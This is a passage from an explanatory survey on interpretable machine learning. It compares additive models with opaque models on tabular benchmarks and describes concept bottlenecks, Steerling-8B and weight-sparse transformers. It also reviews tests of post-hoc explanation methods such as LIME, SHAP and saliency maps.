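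"No strict trade-off" means that a model doesn't have to be opaque to be among the most accurate. A single good additive model is enough to establish that, but a bank could still lose accuracy by picking the wrong additive model. Kruschel and colleagues posted their study in September 2024, so it doesn't cover the opaque models that lead today's rankings.

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) pooled published results from many fields and found no significant average difference between the two kinds of model, either in AUC or in the error in predicting a quantity. Neural networks tended to do better on larger tables and on those with more features, but this advantage narrowed over time. Most of the networks were of a basic type, and many of the papers left out details of the data or the network, so the review can't rule out that some researchers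 set up one kind of model carelessly.

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (January 2026), Billa, Orlandi and colleagues compared sixteen interpretable methods, nine for regression and seven for yes-or-no classification, on 137 regression and 79 classification data sets. They tuned each method on each data set with up to 50 trials. To keep ordinary decision trees readable, they capped them at six levels, though a tree of that depth can still have 64 leaves.

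In regression the methods ranked clearly, with the EBM first. Next came symbolic regression (a search for a short formula that fits the data), an additive model built from neural networks called IGANN, and polynomial regression with a penalty on the number of terms. Plain linear models were in the bottom group. Symbolic regression did best on small data sets and worse on large ones, apparently because it kept choosing very short formulas when the data could have supported longer ones. The EBM lost accuracy when there were many features relative to the number of cases. When one feature tracked the outcome closely, all the methods did about equally well.

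In classification, the ranking of methods mostly disappeared. The EBM had a slight lead and naive Bayes, an old method that treats features as unrelated, was clearly worst, but the other methods' results overlapped. Billa and colleagues could predict the best method from a data set's size, shape and difficulty for regression, but not for classification. A bank predicting loan default therefore has to try several interpretable models on its own data.

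The study also compared GOSDT's sparse trees with ordinary greedy ones. GOSDT's trees were much smaller and only slightly less accurate, but they took about a hundred times as long to train. Training in minutes instead of seconds hardly matters to a bank that refits its model once a year. GOSDT can be less accurate than a greedy method because it finds the best tree for the training data, after a penalty for size and after the analyst has turned every feature into yes-or-no questions, and that tree need not be the best one for new cases.

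### Tabular foundation models

All of these studies leave out tabular foundation models, the strongest current competitors. A developer trains a large neural network in advance on a huge number of artificial tables, so that it learns how outcomes tend to depend on features. *TabPFN-3* (Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that is trained only on artificial tables and can handle a million rows. Instead of fitting a model, the bank would submit its past files together with the new application, and the network would return a risk estimate in one pass.

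This opacity differs from that of the 500 trees. The bank's reviewer has no fixed lending rule to read, even in principle, because the rule depends on both the network's weights and the bank's files. Adding or removing old files can change the predicted risk for every new applicant.

TabArena is a public leaderboard that its maintainers keep updating. In *TabArena* (2025), Erickson, Purucker and colleagues examined 1,053 data sets and kept 51, discarding the others because they were duplicates, had quality or licensing problems, or didn't pose a real prediction task. They tested up to 200 settings per model and chose the range of settings for the EBM with its developers. Models receive Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000, and a model rated 400 points above another is expected to win ten times for every loss.

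Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reproduces the official leaderboard as it stood on 10 June 2026. The last column converts the ratings into expected wins against the EBM.

| Model | Type | Elo rating | Expected share of wins against the EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | Foundation model | 1,673 | 91% |
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1,513 | 80% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,433 | 72% |
| EBM | Additive model | 1,272 | |
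| Random forest, tuned | Averaged trees | 1,171 | 36% |
| Linear or logistic regression | Linear model | 962 | 14% |

The EBM ranks above even a tuned random forest, so on this evidence an interpretable model now wins Breiman's original contest. But opaque models have improved too. LightGBM, an ensemble in which each new tree corrects the errors of the previous ones, should beat the EBM nearly three times in four, and TabPFN-3 should beat it ten times in eleven.

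The top-ranked models are still improving. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a technical report from September, gives the new version 1,866 points and TabPFN-3 1,631 on the same leaderboard. With that 235-point lead, the new version should win about four in five comparisons with its predecessor. In *TabAbax* (2026), a November report that ranks 99 methods on TabArena, TabPFN-3 was 215 points ahead of LightGBM, close to its 240-point lead in June.

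An Elo rating is based on how often a model wins, regardless of the margin, so a model that always wins by a tiny margin looks dominant. TabArena's second measure, improvability, takes the margin into account. It is the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than a given model's, averaged over all the data sets. When TabArena was launched, Erickson and colleagues reported 14.4% for the EBM and 8.3% for LightGBM. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC. If those averages held on a data set where the EBM's AUC is 0.80, the best method would reach about 0.83 and LightGBM about 0.81.

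A difference of one to three hundredths can be worth a lot to a lender with millions of customers, but a small lender might have too few test files to detect it.

Rudin and colleagues' earlier statement that black box models have no performance advantage on tabular data doesn't hold for TabArena as a whole. Kruschel and colleagues' weaker claim holds up better, since the EBM still wins some comparisons and often loses by little. But in 2026 a bank that insists on an additive model should expect to give up some accuracy until its own tests show otherwise. Such a loss seems to be usual in lending. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found a higher average AUC for TabPFN-3 than for CatBoost, another strong boosted-tree method, on 13 of 14 loan-default data sets.

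### How the set-up changes the ranking

Most of these tests split the data at random, so the test cases come from the same period and places as the training cases. A bank, however, has to use data on last year's borrowers to predict whether next year's will repay. *Beyond IID* (2026) covers 142 data sets and, where the task calls for it, tests models on later cases or on entire groups absent from training, such as a new hospital. Foundation models did best on small tables with random splits and remained competitive on later cases in tables of up to 100,000 rows. Boosted trees and conventional neural networks beat them on new groups and on larger tables. Of the eleven models tested, only linear or logistic regression was interpretable, so the benchmark does not show how well an EBM performs when conditions change.

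*When trees still beat tabular foundation models* describes a similar pattern on another benchmark, TabBench V2. Foundation models won about 83% of its 189 classification tasks, all of which used random splits, but boosted trees tended to win on small tables with many categories and on yes-or-no tasks with more than 44,000 rows. The benchmark didn't even include logistic regression.

Tuning can change which model performs better. The researchers who introduced IGANN found that it could outperform the EBM. Billa and colleagues found the reverse, and attribute the difference to the earlier study's settings, which did not allow the EBM to use pairs of features. Kalelioğlu's *Tabular Models Benchmark*, a consultancy's 19-data-set test updated in October 2026, ranks logistic regression slightly above the boosted-tree program XGBoost, whereas on TabArena XGBoost leads linear models by more than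 400 points. A consultant could advise the bank for or against a scorecard by choosing which ranking to cite.

Four of the seven researchers who launched TabArena (Erickson, Purucker, Salinas and Hutter) also helped develop TabPFN-3, so they may have a stake in the benchmark. The TabArena team publishes its code and every model's predictions, so readers can recheck the scores, but the choice of data sets involved judgement.

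TabArena's rating for the EBM is also for a blend of models that is harder to read than a single EBM. To improve each model's score, Erickson and colleagues train it on eight overlapping parts of the data and then blend versions with different settings. The blended EBM has several sets of curves, possibly with different pairs of features, whereas LightGBM loses no readability because nobody could follow it anyway. A bank that wants one printed sheet of curves would have to use a single version of the EBM, which may well score lower.

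Hardly any of these studies tested whether people can read the models. Billa and colleagues counted the nodes in trees and the terms in linear formulas, but made no comparison across different types of model. Their list of interpretable methods includes k-nearest neighbours, which predicts a case from the most similar past cases. That is easy to follow with three features but much harder with 300. Kruschel and colleagues examined their models' plots themselves. Janiesch and co-workers did study users and, according to a summary from TU Dortmund, found that an algorithm classed as interpretable on technical grounds isn't necessarily explainable to its users. The bank can therefore use a benchmark to estimate how much accuracy it would lose with an EBM, but not to learn whether its loan officers would understand the curves.

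### Sending some cases to each kind of model

A bank that finds a real gap on its own files doesn't have to use one model for everybody. A hybrid model has a short set of rules and an opaque model behind it. If a rule covers a case, the rule decides, and every other case goes to the opaque model. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, give an example trained on the COMPAS data about rearrest:

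1. If the person has no prior crimes and is at least 30, predict no rearrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person has more than five prior crimes and is between 24 and 30, predict rearrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has one to three prior crimes and is at least 30, predict no rearrest.
4. Otherwise, ask a random forest.

The model's coverage is the share of cases that the rules decide. At 0% the hybrid is the opaque model, at 100% it is a rule list, and the designer can choose any point in between. Here the rules cover nobody under 24, so the random forest always makes the prediction for a 22-year-old defendant. The rules always cover a 35-year-old with no record, who therefore gets a one-line reason.

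Jabbar Zare and colleagues measured this inequality as the difference in coverage between the best-covered and worst-covered groups. They tested four methods of building hybrids on three data sets, covering rearrest, income and employment, and compared groups by age, gender and race. To approximate the Rashomon set, they trained about 10,000 models on resampled data for each method and data set and kept those whose accuracy was close to a reference model's.

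The gaps were large in nearly all settings. In several, they were close to 100 percentage points, so the rules decided almost every case in one group and almost none in another. With one method on the COMPAS data, African-American defendants generally had lower coverage than the other racial groups.

Inequality was usually greatest when the rules decided between a quarter and three-quarters of the cases. This is partly because overall coverage limits how large the gap in coverage between groups can be. With two groups of equal size and an overall coverage of 90%, the gap can't exceed 20 points, because even if the rules cover everyone in one group, they must still cover 80% of the other. At 50% coverage, the gap can reach 100 points. But hybrids are built to operate in this middle range.

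They tested a simple remedy on two of the methods, which search through rule lists systematically. Whenever the search found a new best list, the program discarded it if the coverage gap in the training data exceeded a limit, such as 5 points. On new cases the gaps shrank substantially, accuracy hardly changed, and the lists grew by few rules or none. Errors often became more equal between groups as well. Among models with high coverage, tightening the limit from 25 points to 5 cut the average gap in the share of actual positives that the model identifies, from about 25 points to about 18.

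The limit did not help individuals whose treatment depended on chance. Among equally accurate hybrids, some people were classified by a rule in about half the models and by the random forest in the rest, and this was as common with the limit as without it. Equal coverage also does not ensure that the people who most need a reason get one. The measure does not account for what the rules predict, so a bank could cover men and women equally with rules that only approve loans, and leave every refusal to the random forest of 500 trees.

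## Benchmarks on images and language

The bank's scorecard is readable partly because its features, such as missed payments, already mean something to people. The features of a photograph are the brightness values of its pixels, and a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 of them. The same pixel may be part of a beak in one photograph and part of the sky in the next. An analyst could fit an additive model with one curve per value, but nobody could learn from the curves how the model recognises a bird. Words have meanings, but these depend on the words around them. "Not" means one thing in "do not lend" and another in "why not lend?", so a model that gives each word a fixed number of points predicts poorly.

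These tasks also have little of the noise that narrows the gap between models in lending, so better models keep their full advantage. The strongest image and language models of late 2026 are all opaque neural networks. Researchers who want a more interpretable model have mostly kept the neural network and changed its structure, either by making its predictions pass through named concepts or by removing nearly all of its internal connections.

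### Concept bottlenecks

A radiologist who grades arthritis in a knee X-ray checks for signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed space between the bones. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built neural networks that work in the same order:

1. The first part of the network, g, turns the pixels x into a score for each concept on a short list.
2. The second part, f, turns those scores into the answer, so the prediction is f(g(x)). It has no other input, and anything in the image that the concept scores don't capture can't affect the answer.

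To train such a network, a developer needs images that experts have labelled twice, once with the concepts and once with the right answer. The concept loss measures how far the scores are from the experts' concept labels, and the task loss measures how far the final answer is from the right one. Joint training minimises

task loss + λ × concept loss

where a larger λ ties the scores more closely to the experts' labels. The developer can also train the two parts separately, with f learning from the experts' own concept labels.

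Suppose f is a simple weighted sum and the network examines one knee. The numbers here are made up.

| Concept (0 to 3) | Network's score | Weight | Contribution | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bone spurs | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Narrowed joint space | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Calcification | 0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Severity | | | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The network outputs a severity of 1.8, which rounds to grade 2. The radiologist sees that the supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image and changes the bone spur score from 2 to 0, which lowers the severity to 0.8, or grade 1. She still can't follow how g got that score from the pixels, because g is as opaque as any other image network. But she can check the score by looking at the X-ray, which she couldn't do with an unexplained severity of 1.8.

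### Knee X-rays and bird photographs

Koh and colleagues compared concept bottlenecks with opaque versions of the same networks. Their medical data came from 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts and a severity grade from 0 to 3. AUC applies to yes-or-no outcomes, so for this four-level grade they used the root mean square error, which is roughly the typical distance from the correct grade but gives large misses extra weight. The opaque network's error was 0.441, while the bottleneck's was 0.418 when its two parts were trained jointly and 0.435 when they learned separately from the experts' labels. The bottleneck lost no accuracy and may have gained a little. It also needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the opaque network.

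The bottleneck did worse on photographs of 200 bird species, which it had to identify from 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The opaque network misidentified 17.5% of the birds, the jointly trained bottleneck 19.9%, and the separately trained bottlenecks about 24%. The knee task is unusually well suited to a bottleneck because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. A hospital shouldn't expect the same result for a disease that doctors can't break down into visible signs. The networks were also small by current standards, so the comparison is weak evidence about today's strongest image models.

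Correcting concepts helped a great deal on the knee data. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten scores with the experts' labels, the error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. A program supplied the right values in this simulation, so the result doesn't show how often a busy radiologist would spot a wrong score or mistakenly change a right one.

Bottlenecks also made fewer errors when backgrounds were misleading. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of scenery for training and then shuffled the scenery for the test. The opaque network's error rose to 62.7%, while the bottlenecks stayed between 48% and 50%. Several species share a wing colour, so a bottleneck learns to recognise that colour against many backgrounds and is less likely to associate it with one of them. The test was artificial and all the models did badly, but a model that is slightly less accurate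 under ordinary conditions could be more accurate when conditions change.

### What the concepts leave out, and what leaks through them

A concept score can carry information about something other than the concept it is named for, a problem known as leakage. For example, a network might give bone spurs a score of 1.83 instead of 2. If joint training puts too little weight on the concept loss, the decimals can encode something else that helps predict the grade, such as which hospital took the X-ray. A radiologist who takes the score as a measure of spurs alone and overwrites it also deletes the hidden information. In a knee model with a λ of only 0.01, Koh and colleagues found that replacing the concept scores with the correct ones made predictions slightly worse, a symptom of poorly aligned concepts.

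One remedy for leakage is to allow only yes-or-no concepts, since graded scores can carry extra information. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), networks restricted in this way leaked little, but they began with much lower accuracy and improved slowly when only a few concepts were corrected. The paper's own method keeps graded scores but penalizes the information they carry. Its accuracy rose steadily as the researchers corrected each group of concepts.

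A list of concepts can also be too short. Koh and colleagues suggested adding a side channel from the image directly to the answer, so that the model can use information the list misses. This makes corrections less reliable. If the side channel also responds to the apparent spur, setting the spur score to 0 removes only part of the spur's effect on the answer, and the radiologist can't tell how much remains. A model that writes text is hard to build without such a channel, because no list covers everything a sentence may be about.

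### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable AI, has built a language model with a concept bottleneck and 8 billion parameters, or learned numbers. The company's February announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), presented it as the first inherently interpretable language model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) described it in full in August, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

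The company first needed a list of concepts for written text in general:

1. A language model attached free-form tags to 44 million short passages, producing about 500 million tags.
2. Software grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates. This left 33,732 concepts, and a language model gave each one a name and a description.
3. A smaller model learned to assign the concepts and labelled the whole training text, about 11 billion passages.

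To check that the concepts made sense to people, Madsen and colleagues showed nine annotators the words most typical of each of 100 concepts, without the concept's name. The annotators recognised a concept in 55% of responses and reported noise in 17%. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, annotators rated the machine-written names 3.98 out of 5 and the human-written ones 3.50. The machine-written names are therefore reasonable, at least when the underlying words have something in common.

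The concept module sits between a 32-layer neural network and the final step that chooses words. The network summarises the context as a list of 4,096 numbers, called the hidden state, and the module splits it into three parts:

hidden state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The unnamed part uses another 101,196 concepts, which the model learns without labels. Two extra losses train this part to capture what the named concepts miss and to avoid repeating them. To keep explanations short, the finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at a time.

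The final step is linear, so each candidate word's score splits exactly into the same three parts. For example, the word "striker" might get 4.0 points from named concepts such as football, 2.4 from unnamed concepts and 0.6 from the remainder, for a total of 7.0. A user can strengthen or weaken a concept to change what the model writes.

This bottleneck is much looser than the one in the knee model. The remainder is whatever the concepts fail to capture, so the three parts always add up to the original hidden state. In normal use, the final step receives the same numbers as it would without the module. Training encourages the model to use the concepts by sometimes dropping the remainder or replacing the model's concept estimates with the correct labels. Madsen and colleagues also tried removing the remainder entirely from a smaller model. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the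 most plausible continuation of a text, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%, and they decided to keep the remainder. The trade-off between performance and interpretability therefore reappeared when everything had to pass through the concepts.

### What Steerling's interpretability costs

Madsen and colleagues measured the module's effect on performance by training pairs of smaller models, one with it and one without, on compute budgets that varied by a factor of about a thousand. They concluded that the module imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as the models scale up. In the pair built like Steerling, the fitted curves imply that ten times as much compute cuts the prediction loss by about 11% without the module and 15% with it.

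That seems to favour the interpretable version, but Madsen and colleagues attribute it largely to the module handicapping small models more than large ones. The list of concepts is the same length whatever the model's size, so the module takes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with 10 million and only 4% in Steerling. The results are good evidence that the interpretable version doesn't fall further behind as models grow within the range they tested, but weaker evidence about models far larger than Steerling, which nobody has yet built this way. Even at 8 billion parameters, the loss was slightly worse than the best-fitting curve had predicted (2.72 against 2.61).

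They also compared Steerling with open models of similar size from other developers. The table gives average scores in per cent, before and after each developer trained its model to follow instructions. The scores in the two columns come from different sets of tests.

| Model | Base model, seven tests | Instruction-trained model, six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
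| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Average without Steerling | 57.8 | 45.4 |

Madsen and colleagues describe the base Steerling model as within about 10% of its peers, which is correct for the average. But it is 23% below OLMo 2, the best of them, and the instruction-trained version is 26% below its peers' average. Average scores also make weak models look closer to strong ones when guessing earns points. On MMLU, an exam with four options per question, Steerling scored 46.4% and Llama 3 scored 65.4%. Guessing would earn 25%, so Steerling's margin over guessing is about half of Llama 3's.

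Some of this gap has causes other than interpretability. The other developers used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Guide Labs also made mistakes unrelated to concepts. Its training text contained little mathematics or code, and late in training the program hid so many words from the model that its MMLU score fell. A second round of training repaired some of the damage. To measure how the concept module affects scores at this size, the company would have to train an otherwise identical opaque model on the same text with the same amount of compute, as it did for the smaller models.

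### How much of Steerling is readable

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 88% of the base model's output scores, and 89% after instruction training. This measure counts named and unnamed concepts together, so it can be high even for a model that relies mainly on unnamed ones. In the "striker" example, concepts account for 6.4 out of 7.0 points, or 91%. The figure would still be 91% if the named concepts supplied 0.4 points and the unnamed ones 6.0.

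The company chose this measure and the three others behind its statement that interpretability improves with scale. The other three test whether the module detects the right concepts, whether named and unnamed concepts overlap, and whether each named concept favours fitting words, as judged by a language model. These are sensible checks of whether the module works as designed, but none tests whether a reader can use its output to catch a mistake. The four measures also don't always improve together. Instruction training slightly raised the share attributed to concepts but nearly doubled the measure of overlap.

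Adjusting a concept inside the model steers its text, but no better than naming the concept in the prompt. In a test on 72 concepts, a language model rated the text from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the chosen concept and how well it read. Adjusting the concept gave a combined score of 1.15 after the second round of training, while naming it in the prompt gave 1.16 before that round.

Most of the computation also happens before the concept module. A user may learn that the concept of football contributed to the word "striker" but can't follow how 32 layers computed that concept. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that the entire model is understandable. Steerling is opaque by the standard of the bank's scorecard, though its last step is partly readable.

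### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI has tried to make the layers themselves readable. Most language models are transformers, neural networks in which components called attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones. The connections between components have strengths called weights, and in an ordinary transformer almost all of them are nonzero. Each component takes part in many unrelated tasks, so tracing one connection soon leads to thousands of others. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained.

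The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components (a circuit) that could do it while every other component was frozen at its average value. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction loss. Removing a circuit's components and leaving the rest intact severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

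One task was to end a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has nine connections and works as follows:

1. In the first layer, one component becomes active at any opening quotation mark.
2. Another component is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. Several layers later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the current position.
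4. The copied signal makes the matching mark the more likely continuation.

Gao and colleagues tested their explanation of a circuit for closing brackets by using it to predict a new kind of error, a stricter test than whether the explanation sounds plausible. In Python, square brackets enclose lists, and a list inside another list needs two closing brackets. They found that the model estimates the nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If so, a very long list should dilute the average and cause the model to close one bracket too few. It did, and long lists caused the same error in ordinary transformers of similar ability.

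Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, in training and in use, as ordinary models of the same ability. For a model of a given total size, setting more weights to zero made circuits smaller and predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant made circuits smaller and predictions better, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider it infeasible to build a frontier model this way, and propose instead to train readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and look for the same circuits in stronger models. They have also begun to link sparse models to existing ordinary transformers.

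Explaining circuits also takes considerable human effort. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of the three circuits they explained in full, even though they had picked tasks that looked simple. The bracket circuit's main components have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and they doubt that anyone could have traced it without knowing the task in advance.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) automated part of this work and asked how many of the surviving weights a short description can explain. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule for those places, such as "after a verb of speaking". They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule counted if this recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect, if restoring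 the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 25%, and if the rule also held up on new text.

By this test, 15% of the sampled non-zero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a reliable description, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. A 2026 design by Drori makes the core of the network sparse but leaves the output step dense, which recovers some of the lost performance. In that model, 9.6% of the weights passed, compared with 1.5% in an ordinary model with the same architecture. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed in the sparse models. Sparsity makes single weights much easier to describe, but most of the non-zero weights still have no short description. Even a description that passes specifies only when a weight matters, so it explains less about how the model reaches its answer than the nine connections of the quotation circuit do.

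## Tests of explanations produced for opaque models

The bank could keep its 500 trees, a hospital could keep its image network, and both could add post-hoc explanations without losing accuracy. But such an explanation can misrepresent the model even when the model's prediction is correct. The best-known tests of explanation methods date from 2018 to 2022. Newer tests have found further instability in the same methods, and similar problems in methods for explaining language models.

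### Local surrogate models

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour on similar cases. For a piece of text, it works as follows:

1. Make several thousand copies of the text, each with some words deleted at random.
2. Run the opaque model on every copy and record its output.
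3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
4. Choose a small number of words, such as ten, and fit a weighted sum of them that minimises the total of: weight of the copy × (opaque model's output − simple model's output)².
5. Show the user the chosen words and whether each one raised or lowered the output.

For photographs, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words. It needs no access to the inside of the model, and explaining a forest of 1,000 trees took less than three seconds on a laptop. Ribeiro and colleagues also described two ways it can fail. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, no list of patches can express that. If the output changes in a complicated way even close to the original case, no short weighted sum will match it. The user can detect this second failure by measuring the mismatch on the altered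 copies.

### Shapley values

SHAP uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among its players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its output for a baseline, such as a typical customer. With d features, the credit for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

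The sum runs over every set S of features other than i. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The result is the change in the output when i switches from the baseline's value to the applicant's, averaged over all the orders in which the features can be switched one at a time.

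Suppose a model outputs 1 (refuse) only if an applicant has missed a payment and recently changed jobs. This applicant has done both, so the case is (1,1). The baseline could be an applicant who has done neither, (0,0), or one who has missed a payment but kept the same job, (1,0).

| Feature that switches first | Missed payment, baseline (0,0) | Job change, baseline (0,0) | Missed payment, baseline (1,0) | Job change, baseline (1,0) |
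|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Job change | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average credit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

If a bank's model refuses only applicants who have a missed payment and meet one other condition, the same refusal has two correct explanations. The first explains why the bank refused this applicant and not someone with a spotless file. The second explains why it refused this applicant and not someone else with a missed payment. An applicant who saw only the second explanation would probably conclude that the missed payment didn't matter, even though deleting it would reverse the decision.

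In practice, SHAP software averages over a background sample of past files. If half of them were like the first baseline and half like the second, the credits would be 0.25 and 0.75. The software also has to take shortcuts, because a model with 40 features has about 550 billion sets S for each feature.

### Counterfactual explanations and saliency maps

A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have led to a different decision, such as "the bank would have approved the loan if you had not missed a payment". Software searches for an altered version of the applicant's file that the model would approve and that differs as little as possible from the real one. The bank can check the explanation by running the model on the altered file. But finding the smallest change requires someone to decide how one missed payment compares with ten more months in a job, because the model does not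 define that comparison.

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) says these explanations are popular partly because firms seem able to offer them without limiting how complex their models are. It also warns that if a firm gives people enough of them, or lets people try out changes freely, it will eventually risk revealing the whole model. A bank that wants to keep its model secret therefore has a reason to ration explanations.

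Saliency maps are used to explain a model's predictions about images. The basic version calculates the gradient, which is how much the score for a label such as "pneumonia" would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. It then highlights the pixels with the largest values. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided Backpropagation removes negative values while working backwards through the network, which gives a cleaner picture. GradCAM uses the network's last image-processing layer to produce a coarse heat map.

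### Maps of randomised networks

A saliency map that explains what a network has learned should change when the learned weights are replaced with random numbers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by randomizing the weights one layer after another, starting from the output. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, and from its combination with GradCAM, hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test.

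Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, but the pattern of positive and negative values lost all resemblance to the original almost immediately. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the training images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it. Some of the maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. A doctor may therefore find a heat map convincing only because it shows the outline of the lung.

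*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) weakened the case against Guided Backpropagation by showing that the test result depends on the task. If a picture contains one object, a trained network and a random one may both produce a map of that object. The study therefore used pictures of two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for the random one. Passing either version of the test doesn't prove a map correct, since nobody knows what the correct map would be.

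### Disagreement between methods

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues applied six explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, to models trained on four data sets. For news articles, they compared the 11 words each method ranked as most important. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one word in ten appeared in the same position on both lists. The methods agreed more on the COMPAS data, which had seven features, than on loan applications, which had twenty.

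Explanation methods showed both their highest and lowest agreement on images. LIME and SHAP agreed on about 95% of the top patches, while the pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image) had a correlation of 0.001.

Some of this disagreement is to be expected because, as with the two baselines for SHAP, methods that measure different things can give different results that are both correct. On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. The first two measure how steeply the output changes at the applicant's values. The other two also account for the size of those values or their distance from a baseline.

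Few users know which question they are asking when they request an explanation. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often met conflicting explanations at work. In a separate exercise, the researchers showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people with experience of machine learning. In 86% of responses, participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

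### Equally accurate models with opposite explanations

Even a single method can give one applicant conflicting reasons if the bank retrains its model. In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (2022), Brunet, Anderson and Zemel compared SHAP explanations on two credit data sets and one from car insurance. For each data set, they trained 100 copies of the best model, which differed only in the random seed that sets the starting weights and the order of the training cases. They also collected the top 36 of 1,224 models with different designs and settings. They explained 1,000 predictions from each model and compared the explanations in pairs.

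| Data set | Different top three, seed only | Reversal in top five, seed only | Different top three, varied models | Reversal in top five, varied models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Credit Card | 51.1% | 9.3% | 79.4% | 54.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 35.6% | 10.4% | 59.9% | 29.0% |
| Safe Driver | 43.4% | 0.6% | 76.6% | 23.6% |

A reversal means that at least one of the main features raised the risk according to one model and lowered it according to the other. The models' decisions were more consistent than the explanations. With the cut-off set to accept half of all applicants, two models disagreed on 4% to 13% of applicants, depending on the data set and the group of models.

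Brunet and colleagues point out that the explanations may have varied because they were faithful, since the models worked differently. Such differences are likely when the Rashomon set is large. Even so, an applicant who closes a credit line because the bank said it counted against her may gain nothing if the bank retrains the model before she reapplies. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) treats this problem as already established in biology, where equally accurate models of gene activity point to different genes.

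In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ruled out retraining as a cause of differing explanations by keeping the model and the applicant fixed. They ran SHAP five times, each time with a new background sample of 100 files. For a neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, the most important feature differed in 43% of comparisons between two runs. On two much smaller data sets, the usual leading feature ranked first in about 96% of runs. Explanations of confident predictions weren't reliably more stable.

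The credits moved only slightly from run to run, but when several features have similar credits, a slight change can alter their order. A refusal letter that lists the top three reasons shows only the order. Hwang and colleagues tried replacing the random sample with a few representative files. The runs then agreed with each other, but the top three features often differed from those calculated with all the training data. The researchers recommend running SHAP several times and reporting the spread. One round of explanations for 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, so five rounds would take about five days.

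### What feature attributions cannot guarantee

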